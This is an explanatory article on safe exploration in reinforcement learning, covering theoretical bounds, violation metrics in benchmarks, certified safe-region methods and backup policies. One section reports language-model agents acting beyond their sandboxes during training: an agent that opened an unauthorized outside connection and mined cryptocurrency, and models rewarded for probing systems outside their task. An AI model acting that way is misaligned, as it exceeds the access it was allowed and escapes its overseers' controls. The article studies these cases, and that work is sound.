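In a task with many states, an action can also be unsafe because of where it leads. The agent keeps a table in which every state-action pair starts out as safe, and it marks a pair as unsafe in two cases:

- The action causes damage.
- The action leads to a state in which every action is already marked.

The second rule spreads the information backwards from unsafe states to doomed ones. The agent never has to estimate a probability, because one bad outcome is enough to mark a pair for good. Castellano and colleagues prove that the expected number of samples until the table is correct is at most

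$$(L+1)\,\frac{SA}{\rho}\,\ln(SA+1)$$

where $\rho$ is the smallest probability of any possible transition, and the lag $L$ is the largest number of steps between an unsafe action and the damage it may cause. With 100 states, 4 actions, $\rho = 0.01$ and $L = 10$, this is about 2.6 million. The rough formula for finding a near-optimal policy gave 40 billion for a task of the same size, because that requires precise estimates of value. It takes much less experience to find out what is dangerous than to find out what is best.

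The same number limits how often the agent takes an unsafe action, but very loosely. The limit on actual damage is tighter, because the agent stops using a pair as soon as it causes damage. Each pair can therefore cause damage at most once, so there can be at most 400 damaging events in the example.

The theorem assumes that the numbers of states and actions are finite, that no possible transition has a probability below $\rho$, and that the agent can try any state-action pair at any time, as in a simulator. Castellano and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot avoid unsafe events during training, since it starts without a model. Bharadhwaj and colleagues used a safety critic that also learned from failure signals, and their agent kept failing early in training when the target was zero failures.

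Unless the agent knows $\rho$ and $L$, it also can't tell when it has finished learning, because it can never rule out a rare bad outcome that hasn't happened yet. If it knows both, it can calculate that about 10.5 million samples are enough for 95% confidence in the example.

If the designers accept a small amount of damage, one bad outcome is no longer enough to reject a machine. Suppose they allow machines to cause damage in up to 10% of uses. The agent then needs a statistical test for each machine, and the test needs some slack. If the test has at most a 5% chance of rejecting a machine that causes damage in 5% of uses or fewer, it may take about 146 uses on average to reject one just over the 10% limit. By then, the machine will have caused damage about 15 times, instead of once.

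Castellano and colleagues also tried the method on a simulated robot that moves around an obstacle in a walled square. They divided the robot's position and heading into 3,528 cells and trained the table for two million episodes, each ending after a collision or 100 steps. An agent that used this table while learning to drive to a goal reached it in all 100 test runs. A standard Q-learning agent reached it in 49, even after 50,000 episodes. The comparison does not count the collisions that occurred while the table was being trained.

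### Danger that the agent never needs to meet

These guarantees become weaker as the number of states grows, so they are of little use for a car with billions of states. However, the agent needs to know only about the unsafe actions it might otherwise take.

Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, consider an agent that starts with a fixed policy, called the nominal policy. Whenever the nominal action is unsafe, the agent should take the safe action closest to it. The critical set consists of the unsafe actions that are at least as close to the nominal action as the closest safe one. It includes only actions in states from which failure is still avoidable.

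Suppose the car is 12 m from the wall, moving at 10 m/s, and chooses a deceleration that it holds for one second. It must brake at 3.77 m/s² or more, or even full braking afterwards will not stop it in time. The nominal policy brakes at only 3 m/s². The critical set in this state is therefore every action within 0.77 m/s² of the nominal action, from 2.23 to 3.77 m/s². Braking at 1 m/s² would also end in a crash, but the agent doesn't need to learn this, because 3.77 m/s² is safe and closer to the nominal action.

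Massiani and colleagues prove that an agent with an estimate of which actions are safe will behave exactly as it should if the estimate meets two conditions:

- It includes the closest safe action in every state from which failure is avoidable.
- It excludes the whole critical set.

The estimate may be wrong about everything else. The agent can therefore explore by choosing, from the actions it currently believes are safe, the one closest to the nominal action. If its estimate still includes a critical action, this rule will lead the agent to take it and learn from the failure.

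This limits how much danger the agent must face, but the agent learns about the critical set by failing in it. In the car example, the set contains infinitely many braking forces, so the number of crashes depends on how well the agent generalizes from one to the next. Massiani and colleagues used a Gaussian process to generalize in this way for a simulated hovering vehicle with one state variable and one action. They started with a cautious estimate and restarted the vehicle after each failure. In 20 episodes totaling 196 steps, the vehicle failed four times, the last time in episode 15. The final policy differed from the ideal one by 2% of the range of actions on average, although the estimate still left out 43% of the safe state-action pairs.

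The reduction depends on the nominal policy. When Massiani and colleagues replaced it with one that picks actions at random, the critical set grew to include every action that leads from a safe state into a doomed one, and the agent had to learn almost the entire boundary. The theorem also assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes, that failure ends the run and that the nominal policy doesn't change. In reinforcement learning the policy changes, and the critical set changes with it. Massiani and colleagues leave open how much extra exploration this requires.

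### Counting violations in benchmarks

There are few useful bounds on unsafe visits for agents that use neural networks, so researchers count violations in simulated tasks. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, expected training to move from simulators into the real world, where a robot should never injure people while exploring. OpenAI released their test tasks in *Safety Gym* (2019), along with a standard way to compare how well algorithms avoid harmful mistakes while learning. *Safety Gym* gave the example of a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having to experience them.

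One measure is the average cost per episode over all of training. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, this is the number of unsafe steps divided by the number of episodes. More recent benchmarks often compare the average cost per episode with a limit. *CRAX* (2026) measures cumulative violation, the average amount by which the cost exceeds the limit during training, as a fraction of that limit. *CSPO* (2026) measures violation frequency, the share of training epochs in which the average cost exceeds the limit, but excludes the first 30% of training.

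These measures can make the same training run look very different. Suppose an agent trains for 100 epochs of 20 episodes each, with a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode. It averages 100 unsafe steps per episode in the first 30 epochs and 10 after that.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Unsafe steps per episode, final policy | 10 (within the limit) |
| Violation frequency after the first 30% of training | 0 |
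| Cumulative violation, as a fraction of the limit | 0.9 |
| Average unsafe steps per episode over all training | 37 |
| Total unsafe steps | 74,000 |

The first two measures make the agent look perfectly safe, even though it took 60,000 unsafe steps in the first 30 epochs. Starting the count late makes sense for measuring how stable a method is once it has learned the basics, but it is a poor way to measure exploration risk because it leaves out the period when the agent knows least.

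The total number of unsafe visits depends on every policy the agent used during learning, so it can't be determined from the final policy alone. For example, suppose one learner crashes with probability $1/k$ in episode $k$, and another crashes in each of its first 5,000 episodes and never again. After 10,000 episodes, the second has the safer policy, but it has crashed 5,000 times, compared with about ten times for the first.

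Policies are often still not very safe after training. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested PPO-Lagrangian, a widely used method, on a simulated car. After one or two million training steps, the policies broke the safety limit in 20.8% of test episodes, and 13.2% of episodes ended in what the paper counts as a catastrophe. Adding safety signals from a model that interprets images made no detectable difference.

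### Why constrained algorithms still break the limit

PPO-Lagrangian belongs to a family of methods that subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to the cost times a multiplier $\lambda$. After each batch of episodes, the program adjusts the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\{0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C - d)\}$$

Here $C$ is the average cost in the batch, $d$ is the limit, and $\eta$ is a step size. If $\lambda$ starts at zero, it rises only after the agent has exceeded the limit. Suppose the limit is 25, the agent averages 60 unsafe steps per episode, and $\eta = 0.01$. Each batch raises $\lambda$ by 0.35. If the agent changes its behaviour only once $\lambda$ reaches 3.5, it takes 12,000 unsafe steps over ten batches of 20 episodes before it changes. When the cost later falls below the limit, $\lambda$ falls too, and the agent may exceed the limit again. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*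 warns that these methods don't guarantee zero violations while the multiplier is adapting.

At each update, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) looks for the policy change that most improves the reward while keeping the predicted cost within the limit. It predicts the cost using an estimate from past episodes and a linear approximation around the current policy, which is reliable only for small changes.

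Comparisons from 2026 find violations during training with both approaches:

- In *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the cost under PPO-Lagrangian swung widely during training and often exceeded the limit of 25. A related method, RCPO, also exceeded it often. The paper's own method, which pays special attention to rare high costs, stayed within the limit on all tasks.
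- *SteinGate* (2026) reports that two Lagrangian methods stayed above the limit for long periods, and that CPO and RCPO stayed close to it or above it.
- In *CRAX*, a penalty-based method called P3O learned faster than both Lagrangian methods on five of eight tasks, but it also had the highest cumulative violation on seven of them. On a task with a running humanoid, it exceeded the limit by more than 100% on average over the whole of training.
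- *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) counts the share of episodes that break the limit. With its own method, this share fell quickly on two simpler tasks. With a four-legged robot and a racing car, it was low towards the end of training.

*SafeOR-Gym* (2025) extends such counts to problems in industrial planning and operations, and tracks breaches per episode during training for eight algorithms.

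Most of these papers introduce a new method and compare it with older ones, so the new method is likely to do well. However, the papers consistently report that established methods often exceed their limits while learning. An agent that stays within a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode may still take up to 250,000 unsafe steps over 10,000 episodes.

### Unsafe actions in real training

Reports of damage from training on physical machines are harder to find than counts from simulations, although the robot neck of Raffin and colleagues is one case. More evidence comes from language-model agents, which learn to use software tools by running commands on real computers. Developers usually confine these agents to sandboxes, isolated environments that are supposed to contain any damage.

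*Let It Flow* (2025), the technical report on Alibaba's ROME agent, describes unsafe actions that reached beyond the sandbox. The developers first learned of them when a cloud firewall flagged a burst of security violations from their training servers. They suspected a configuration error or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred across several runs. When they compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records, the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was using tools and running code. The agent had opened an unauthorized connection to an outside computer and had used some of the training hardware to mine cryptocurrency. Neither action was part of its tasks or needed to complete them.

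The report attributes this behaviour to the agent's use of tools under reinforcement learning, but it does not establish how the agent came to try these actions or whether they ever increased its reward. The developers responded by building training scenarios with hidden security risks and examples of how to complete them safely.

Accidental damage seems to be much more common. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), agents frequently crash their environment by accident during reinforcement learning, and the system counts the attempt as a failure. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), a paper on the infrastructure for this training, notes that such damage can also affect other tasks on the same machines. In one case, an agent searched through all the files on its system and triggered a bug that crashed the operating system's kernel. In another, commands meant for a separate test machine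 ran in the agent's own environment and crashed it. Neither action looks obviously dangerous in advance, so a designer would have had trouble listing it as forbidden.

When a crash counts as a failed attempt, the agent gets something like the damage signal in Castellano and colleagues' theorem and can learn to avoid what caused the crash. The ROME developers found out about the violations from a firewall outside the training process. Unless someone feeds such alerts back into training, the agent has no signal to learn from, and no bound on the number of unsafe actions applies.

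The reward can even favour unsafe actions. In a 2026 report on a security incident, OpenAI found that models had sometimes earned reward in training by probing computer systems outside their task. It also found that this behaviour became more frequent over the part of one training run that it examined. The incident, a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, happened during an evaluation, not during training.

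## When can an agent explore outward from a known safe region?

An agent that can identify unsafe states only by visiting them has to visit some. An agent can avoid them, with high probability, if it starts in a region it knows to be safe and can tell from measurements there that the neighbouring states are safe too. It then moves into those states, measures again and extends the region. The designers have to supply the starting region, called the safe seed, and a limit on how quickly safety can change between states.

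### Certifying the neighbours

Let $g(s)$ be the safety value of state $s$, for example how well the ground there holds a rover's wheels. The state is safe if $g(s) \ge h$. The agent does not know $g$, but it gets a noisy reading wherever it goes. It also knows a Lipschitz constant $L$ for $g$, so it knows that safety falls by at most $L$ per metre. The usual method has five steps:

1. Start with the safe seed as the certified region.
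2. Use the readings so far to compute a lower bound $l(s')$ on the safety of states $s'$ in the region.
3. Certify every state $s$ for which some $s'$ in the region satisfies $l(s') - L\,\|s-s'\| \ge h$.
4. Keep only the certified states that the agent can reach from the region and leave again without passing through uncertified ones.
5. Among the states from which the region might still grow, go to the one whose safety is most uncertain, take a reading there and return to step 2.

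Suppose the lower bound on safety at some point is 0.6 above the limit and $L = 2$. The agent can certify everything within 0.3 m, because safety cannot fall by more than 0.6 over that distance. If the designers wrongly set $L$ to 1, the agent certifies everything within 0.6 m. If safety actually falls by 2 per metre, it could reach the limit after 0.3 m and be 0.6 below it at the edge of the certified area.

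The safe region usually grows in smaller and smaller steps. Suppose safety is 0.7 above the limit at the start and falls by 1 per metre, and each lower bound is 0.1 below the true value. With $L = 2$, the agent first certifies 0.3 m. The lower bound there is 0.3 above the limit, which certifies another 0.15 m, and the next step adds 0.075 m. The agent never gets past 0.6 m, although the ground is safe up to 0.7 m. More readings at each stop would tighten the bounds and let the agent get closer to the true edge.

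### From returning home to CoLSafe-MDP

Step 4 comes from Moldovan and Abbeel, who call a policy safe if, whenever someone recalls the agent, it can get home with at least a chosen probability. This is stricter than requiring the agent to be certain that a way back exists. Suppose the agent knows that one of two paths leads home and the other is fatal, but each is equally likely to be the safe one. It will get home only half of the time. A single return policy therefore has to work well enough across all the maps that the agent considers possible.

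Moldovan and Abbeel proved that deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard in general. They replaced the safety condition with a stricter one that a computer can check efficiently, so the agent stays safe but may reject some safe policies. They also let the agent's beliefs about different states be correlated, because it has to learn about a state before visiting it.

Gaussian processes provide a systematic way to use such correlations. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, trace this line of work back to SafeOpt (2015), which uses a Gaussian process to bound an unknown safety function and tests only inputs that are safe with high probability. SafeOpt can jump to any input it has certified, such as a new setting for a controller. A rover has to drive to each new location, so later methods added the checks on reaching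 and leaving each state. One of these methods, SNO-MDP (2020), first explores safely and then maximizes reward, with guarantees for both. But a Gaussian process's computing time grows with the cube of the number of readings, so ten times as many readings take a thousand times as long.

The method of Murali and colleagues, CoLSafe-MDP, replaces the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the readings taken within a distance $\lambda$. Each new reading changes only a few stored sums per nearby state, so the cost of an update does not grow with the amount of data. If all readings within $\lambda$ count equally and there are $N$ of them, the estimate is off by at most

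$$\beta = L\lambda + \sigma\,\frac{\sqrt{1+N}}{N}\,\sqrt{2\ln\Big(\frac{2S}{\delta}\sqrt{1+N}\Big)}$$

where $\sigma$ measures the noise and $S$ is the number of states. With probability at least $1-\delta$, this holds for all states and all times at once. The first term allows for real differences between nearby states, and the second for noise.

Their tests used $L = 0.08$, $\lambda = 1$, $\sigma = 0.04$ and $\delta = 0.05$. On a grid of 400 cells, $\beta$ is 0.33 after one reading, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. More readings cannot bring it below 0.08. A smaller $\lambda$ would lower this floor, but then fewer readings would count towards each estimate.

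If every bound holds and every state in the region is safe, any newly certified state has $g(s) \ge g(s') - L\|s-s'\| \ge l(s') - L\|s-s'\| \ge h$, so it is safe too. The 95% probability therefore covers the whole run. Exploration ends once uncertainty is below a chosen level $\bar\beta$ everywhere in the region, where $\bar\beta$ must be greater than $L\lambda$. For $\bar\beta = 0.1$ in the example, the agent needs up to 97 readings per cell. If no two certified cells are more than 38 moves apart, this takes at most about 1.5 million moves. Murali and colleagues point out that a real run is much shorter, because each reading also reduces uncertainty about neighbouring cells.

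After that, the agent's policy is within $2\bar\beta/(1-\gamma)$ of the best policy that stays in safe, reachable states. With $\bar\beta = 0.1$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, this bound is 20, a fifth of the range of possible values.

Murali and colleagues tested CoLSafe-MDP in a simulation based on orbital images of Mars. The terrain was a 40 by 40 grid, and about a sixth of the cells were unsafe because they sloped more than 29 degrees. CoLSafe-MDP had no violations, while SNO-MDP had one during exploration. CoLSafe-MDP also needed less computing time to explore (0.79 seconds against 10.73), and its final policy earned a higher average reward (0.98 against 0.57). The paper also reports 1,979 certified states against 674 for SNO-MDP. The grid has only 1,600 cells, so 1,979 cannot be a count of different safe cells, and the claim of "nearly three times as many" safe states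 is doubtful.

The method was also cautious. Safety in this test was defined as minus the tangent of the slope, so the floor of 0.08 meant the rover could extend its region only from places where it estimated a slope below about 25 degrees. Murali and colleagues acknowledge that CoLSafe-MDP needs more iterations than its rival to expand the region, so it saves computing time but not experience.

CoLSafe-MDP works only if the number of states is finite and the agent has an exact model of where each action leads. The rover has such a model, though it doesn't have a map of which ground is safe. The car's designers know where the wall is but not how strong the brakes are, so they can't give the car an exact model.

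### Why the region cannot grow without continuity

Yang and colleagues study an agent that does not know where its actions lead. For each state and action, its model lists the next states that are still possible, always including the true one. A feasible zone is a set of state-action pairs in which every state satisfies the safety limit and every possible next state has an action in the zone. An agent that stays in such a zone never violates the limit.

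Almost all safe exploration methods assume that the environment changes gradually from state to state. Yang and colleagues prove why they have to. Suppose the agent has found the largest feasible zone for its current model:

1. For the zone to grow, some state-action pairs outside it must become acceptable.
2. Under the old model, at least one of these pairs had a possible next state outside even the larger zone. Otherwise the zone would already have included them.
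3. The new model must have crossed that next state off the list.
4. All the agent's data come from inside the old zone, so data from inside must have ruled out a possibility outside.

If the brakes' behavior at 6 m/s could be unrelated to their behavior at 5 m/s, no number of stops from 5 m/s would make it safe to try 6 m/s. Yang and colleagues conclude that the agent needs some form of continuity, and they use a Lipschitz constant for the transitions, but the proof requires only some relationship between what happens inside the safe region and what happens outside it. For example, if the designers know that the brakes give the same deceleration at every speed, a single stop from 5 m/s is enough to predict what happens at 6 m/s.

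Yang and colleagues' algorithm alternates between two steps. It finds the largest feasible zone for the current model, then collects all the data it can inside that zone and removes from the model every next state that the data and the Lipschitz constant rule out. The zone never shrinks and the model never gets less precise. Eventually both stop changing, at a point they call the equilibrium of safe exploration. The zone is then the largest that can be certified with the model, and the model is the most precise that data from the zone allow. Because more data from the zone will not help, the agent needs a stronger assumption about how the environment behaves to explore further.

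The equilibrium can be much smaller than the true feasible zone. In three simulated tasks, the agent committed no violations and found all of the true zone for a cart with 1,271 combinations of position and speed, 96% of it for a unicycle near an obstacle, but only 52% for a pendulum. Part of the shortfall may come from an approximation. Working out exactly which next states are impossible is NP-hard, so the practical version removes only those that fail a simpler test.

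The size of the safe seed also mattered a great deal. In the cart task, the agent had the exact true model in a small area around standstill. It found the entire feasible zone when that area had a radius of 2, but only 0.44% of the zone with a radius of 1 and 0.04% with a radius of 0. Exploration ends almost at once unless the first zone provides enough information to certify the next one.

### Unknown dynamics in continuous spaces

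When states and actions are continuous, the agent cannot list them all, so *ACTSAFE* (As, Sukhija et al., 2024) certifies whole policies instead of states. The agent knows the reward and cost of each state and action but has to learn how the system moves. It models this motion with a Gaussian process whose error bounds contain the true motion with high probability. The safe seed is a set of policies known to be safe, perhaps from a simulator or demonstrations.

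ActSafe counts a policy as safe if its expected total cost stays within a limit under the worst model that still fits the data. In the first stage, it picks the safe policy that visits the states where the model is most uncertain. The new data narrow the range of plausible models, so worst-case costs fall and more policies count as safe. After a set number of episodes, the agent stops seeking out uncertain states and maximizes reward among the safe policies.

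In the theory, a policy $\pi'$ that is already safe certifies another policy $\pi$ if the worst-case cost of $\pi'$, plus a distance between the two, is within the limit. If their actions differ by a small amount $x$ at each of $T$ steps, this distance is

$$T\,\Big(L_c + \frac{T\,C_{\max}L_f}{\sigma}\Big)\,x$$

where $L_c$ and $L_f$ are Lipschitz constants for the cost and the motion, $C_{\max}$ is the highest cost per step, and $\sigma$ is the noise in the motion. Suppose there are 100 steps, the three constants are 1, the noise is 0.1, and the safe policy has a worst-case cost of 20 under a limit of 25. Then $x$ can be at most 0.00005. The practical version of ActSafe skips this rule and checks each new policy directly against the learned model.

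As and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode. After finitely many episodes, the policy is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best one that the safe set can grow to include. The number of episodes in the theorem rises with at least the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that number by at least 64. A limit on expected cost still allows occasional accidents.

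ActSafe, using Gaussian processes, explored two simulated tasks, a pendulum and a pole on a cart, for ten episodes without incurring any safety penalty. A version that planned with its average model instead of the worst case broke the safety limit but earned more reward afterwards. For tasks in which the agent receives only camera images, As and colleagues used neural networks and gave every agent 200,000 warm-up steps without penalties for unsafe behaviour. ActSafe then committed far fewer violations than the comparison methods. However, these results do not show that an agent can learn such a task safely from the start, which As and colleagues call impractical for a network with random initial weights and no other knowledge.

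Finding the worst plausible model is usually too hard to do exactly. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore draw $M$ random models from the Gaussian process and require the policy to be safe in all of them. As data come in, the program clips each model to fit the current error bounds. If $M$ is large enough, at least one of the models is close to the truth, and a policy that is safe in that model with a little room to spare is safe in reality. To have a model within $\zeta$ of the truth with probability $1-\delta$, it is enough that

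$$M \ge \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln\!\big(1 - e^{-n(B^2/2 + \phi(\zeta))}\big)}$$

Here $n$ is the number of state variables, $B$ is a known bound on how far the truth is from the designers' initial model, and $e^{-\phi(\zeta)}$ is the probability that a random function stays within $\zeta$ of zero everywhere. With $n = 4$, $B = 2$, $\phi = 3$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this comes to about 1.5 billion models. Vignola and colleagues found that far fewer are enough in practice, but the proof does not cover those smaller numbers.

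Their method also explores more selectively than ActSafe. The agent maximizes reward from the first episode, but its policy must pass through at least a set amount of uncertainty. If the most rewarding safe policy already meets this requirement, the agent follows that policy. Once no safe policy can meet it, there is little left to learn, so the agent stops exploring. On the pendulum task, their method found a good policy sooner than ActSafe.

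The designers also tested the idea on a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a pile of tyres. They trained the first policy on recorded drives, and the car then continued learning on the track. In three runs it earned more reward than the first policy and stayed within its cost limit, whereas a version that relied on the average prediction had higher costs from collisions. This test used a set of neural networks, to which the safety theorem does not apply. As in ActSafe, the limit is on expected cost, and someone has to return the car to the start after each episode.

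Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, remove both of these limitations. Their agent learns in one continuous run and, with high probability, respects the limits at every step. Each plan must end in a known safe set under every plausible model, but the agent can replan before returning there. Under at least one plausible model, the plan must also reach a state where the agent would learn something. If that model is roughly right, the agent reaches that state, and if not, it learns from the difference between where the model predicted it would go and where it ended up.

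### Linear models and known safe actions

The agent can certify actions much further away if it knows that costs are linear. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang, 2021) assumes that rewards, transitions and costs are weighted sums of known features. The cost of every action must stay within a limit $\tau$. The agent calculates the highest cost each action could have, given its data, and chooses only among actions for which this is at most $\tau$. With high probability, it never exceeds the limit.

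For this to work from the first step, the agent must know one safe action in every state. Suppose the cost limit is 0.5, the known action has a cost of 0.2, and no action has a cost above 1. The agent can immediately try a blend of 37.5% untried action and 62.5% known action, because its cost is at most 0.5. If the result shows that the new action has a cost of 0.6, the agent can raise that action's share to 75%.

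Exploring outward by blending a known safe action with an untried one works only if the blended actions exist. A brake pedal meets this condition because a driver can press it a little harder each time, but a switch with two positions does not. Amani and colleagues give an example with just two actions whose costs depend on different weights. Trying the known action gives the agent no information about the other's cost, so it repeats the known one forever, even though the other is also safe and earns more reward. They also have a version that does not need blended actions. It picks actions at random and limits only the expected cost of each choice, so a single action can exceed the limit.

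Caution also slows learning. The regret is of the same order as for a comparable algorithm without a safety limit, multiplied by

$$\kappa = \frac{2H}{\tau - c_0} + 1$$

where $H$ is the number of steps per episode and $c_0$ is the cost of the known safe action. (If this cost varies, the highest one counts.) With $H = 10$, $\tau = 0.5$ and $c_0 = 0.2$, $\kappa$ is about 68. If the known action costs 0.47, $\kappa$ rises to about 668, because there is much less room for trying anything new.

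Assuming that every state has a safe action is a strong assumption, because it in effect rules out states from which harm is unavoidable. Wachi, Hashimoto and Hashimoto (2024), in *Long-Term Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, object that even a Formula 1 driver has no safe action at 100 km/h one metre from a brick wall. The assumption suits problems in which each action is harmful or harmless in itself, such as choosing a drug dose with no delayed effects, whereas the difficulty in driving lies mostly in what an action leads to later.

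### What lies beyond the danger zone

All these methods find the best policy within the region they can certify as safe, but a better one may lie outside it. Suppose a rover earns a reward of 0.6 per step on its side of a band of steep ground and could earn 0.9 on the other side. If every route across is too steep, staying on its side is the best it can safely do. But if there is a safe pass that is too narrow or too close to the slope limit to certify, the rover loses 0.3 per step for as long as it operates.

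Being able to jump over the band of unsafe states would not help an agent that relies only on a Lipschitz constant. From each state it visits, the agent can certify only states that are closer than the nearest unsafe one, so it can reach the other side only by going around the band in small certified steps.

The same thing can happen with policies. Suppose a drone is flying along a canyon, cannot slow down or turn back, and has to pass a rock pillar on the left or right. Both routes are safe, but any gradual change from one to the other includes policies that hit the pillar. The near-optimality theorem of Vignola and colleagues therefore covers only policies that the agent can reach from its starting policies through a continuous series of safe ones. Prajapat and colleagues make the same restriction and say that an agent cannot hope to discover policies outside this set without risking unsafe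 ones.

If designers know of a second safe area, they can let the agent start there too. Yang and colleagues mention this as the way to reach separate parts of the feasible zone. The designers need information that the agent could not have gathered safely on its own.

### When nobody knows the constants

The strongest practical objection is that the guarantees treat $L$ and the corresponding bound $B$ for Gaussian processes as known, when in practice they rarely are. Murali and colleagues argue that a Lipschitz constant is at least easier to estimate from data than $B$.

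According to As and colleagues, safe Bayesian optimization, the field that SafeOpt belongs to, has tuned real systems in few trials, none of them unsafe, though only for simple controllers with a handful of parameters. So workable settings can be found, but researchers often seem to find them by trial and error. To reproduce SNO-MDP's published results, Murali and colleagues had to use different settings from the original paper's. Amani and colleagues derive the width of their error bounds in theory, then treat it as a tuning parameter in their experiments. This is harmless in a simulator, but tuning a constant on a real machine until the violations stop means that some violations happen first.

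A constant that is too low can admit unsafe states, so designers may prefer to guess high. Yang and colleagues measured what this costs in the cart task, where the true constant is 1.73:

| Constant used | Share of the true feasible zone found |
|---|---|
| 1.73 | 100% |
| 1.90 | 100% |
| 2.00 | 1.08% |
| 2.50 | 0.84% |

An overestimate of 10% only slowed exploration, while one of 16% almost stopped it. In the pendulum task, raising the constant from 3 to 4 cut the share from 52% to under 9%. These are small simulated tasks and the threshold will differ elsewhere, but they show that a large safety factor can keep the agent stuck in the safe region it starts with.

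Yang and colleagues suggest starting with a high estimate of the constant and lowering it until the agent finds a reasonable solution, without going below the true value. But the agent has no sure way of knowing when the estimate is too low. They also describe a statistical method, which finds the steepest slope between pairs of data points in each of many samples and extrapolates from these to the steepest slope overall. But the data come from the region the agent already knows, and the environment may be steeper outside it.

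The car's stopping distance at speed $v$ is $v^2/10$ metres, so its slope is $v/5$. An agent that has driven at up to 6 m/s has seen slopes of up to 1.2. If it uses 1.2 as its Lipschitz constant, it concludes from its 3.6 m stop at 6 m/s that it needs at most $3.6 + 4 \times 1.2 = 8.4$ m to stop from 10 m/s. The true distance is 10 m, so a car that starts braking 8.4 m from the wall hits it at 4 m/s.

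Smaller steps make the mistake much less serious. At 6.5 m/s, the predicted stopping distance with the same constant is 4.2 m, which is only 2.5 cm too short, so a margin of 10 cm would be ample. The agent can update its constant after that stop and try a slightly higher speed. But the designers need another constant to choose the margin: how quickly the slope can change.

Physics can sometimes supply an upper limit that does not depend on the agent's data. If the brakes are guaranteed to give a steady deceleration of at least 4 m/s², the stopping distance rises by at most $v/4$ metres for each extra metre per second of speed, or 1.75 m at speeds up to 7 m/s. From its stop at 6 m/s, the agent can then conclude that it needs at most 5.35 m to stop from 7 m/s. The guarantee alone would give a limit of 6.1 m, and the true distance is 4.9 m.

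## Can a backup policy, a safety filter or a mentor replace dangerous trials?

An agent that explores outward from a safe region has to work out for itself which states it can safely try next. Its designers can spare it much of this work if they already have, for example, a cautious policy that takes over in time, a filter that blocks unsafe actions, a person the agent can ask, or a simulator in which crashes do no damage. The agent may then need no dangerous trials of its own, but someone still has to find out what is dangerous.

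### Handing over to a backup policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, present an algorithm called SOOPER, in which two policies share control of the agent. An optimistic policy looks for reward and for states where the agent's model is uncertain. A cautious backup policy, which the designers train beforehand in a simulator or on recorded data, takes over when the cost might exceed a budget $d$ for the episode. At each step $t$, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost still to come, $\bar Q_c(s_t,a_t)$. This estimate assumes that the agent takes the optimistic policy's action once and then follows the backup policy. The action goes ahead only if

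$$c_0 + \gamma c_1 + \dots + \gamma^{t-1} c_{t-1} + \gamma^t\,\bar Q_c(s_t,a_t) < d$$

Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action.

Suppose the car's backup policy is to brake fully, and the chance of a crash must not exceed 1%. Before coasting for another step, the car calculates the worst-case chance of a crash if it coasts for that step and then brakes. If the result is 0.4%, it coasts. If the same calculation gives 3% a step later, it brakes. Braking at that point is safe enough on average, because the earlier calculation already included it.

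Ideally, $\bar Q_c$ would be the highest expected cost under any model that fits the data, but this is too hard to compute. SOOPER instead uses its average model and adds a penalty at each step, equal to the model's uncertainty times

$$\lambda = \bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{n})\,\beta}{\sigma}$$

Here $n$ is the number of state variables, $\beta$ is the width of the model's error bounds in standard deviations, $\sigma$ is the noise in the motion, and $\bar C$ is the highest cost per step (or a bound on the kernel, if that is larger). With $\gamma = 0.99$, $n = 4$, $\beta = 2$, $\sigma = 0.1$ and $\bar C = 1$, $\lambda$ is 5,940. An uncertainty of 0.001 adds about 6 to the estimated cost of a step whose true cost is at most 1. With $\lambda$ this large, the backup policy would stay in control almost everywhere until the model was extremely accurate.

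The optimistic policy trains inside the learned model, where it can try unsafe actions without harm. When the agent would have to hand over to the backup policy, the simulated run ends and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of the reward the backup policy would have earned from there. It therefore learns to avoid a handover only when it can safely do better. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect data that improve the model, so that more actions pass the safety check.

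Wendl and colleagues prove two theorems about this method:

1. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the expected cost stays within the budget in every episode.
2. With the same probability, the regret over $K$ episodes, compared with the best policy that meets the budget, is at most of order $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{K}$.

The information gain $\Gamma$ measures how much the data could reveal about the motion, and it also grows with $K$. Up to logarithmic factors, the second bound grows more slowly than $K$ only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than $K^{1/7}$, which requires a very smooth system. This bound covers the reward lost while learning, whereas the theorem for ActSafe covers only the final policy.

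The theorems assume Gaussian noise, known Lipschitz constants, a known bound on how irregular the motion is, and a calibrated model. The backup policy must also meet the budget under every model the designers initially consider possible, and its expected cost from every state must be no higher than that of the best permitted policy. This is a demanding requirement for a backup policy that has only driven slowly and may have to take over in a fast bend.

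In the main experiments, Wendl and colleagues trained backup policies in simulations with altered dynamics and then let the agents continue learning under the correct dynamics. SOOPER met the cost limit throughout training on all five tasks. On each task, it earned at least as much reward as any other method that met the limit. It also worked from camera images on a task with a pole on a cart, and with a backup policy trained on two million recorded transitions.

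They also tested it on a remote-controlled race car that receives commands 60 times a second and has to reach a goal behind three tyres. The backup policy came from a simulator based on the car's physics. Over five runs with different random seeds, the final policy earned about twice as much reward as the backup policy, and the average cost stayed within the limit throughout. The model was an ensemble of neural networks, as in the simulated tasks, so it is not guaranteed to have the calibration that the theorems require.

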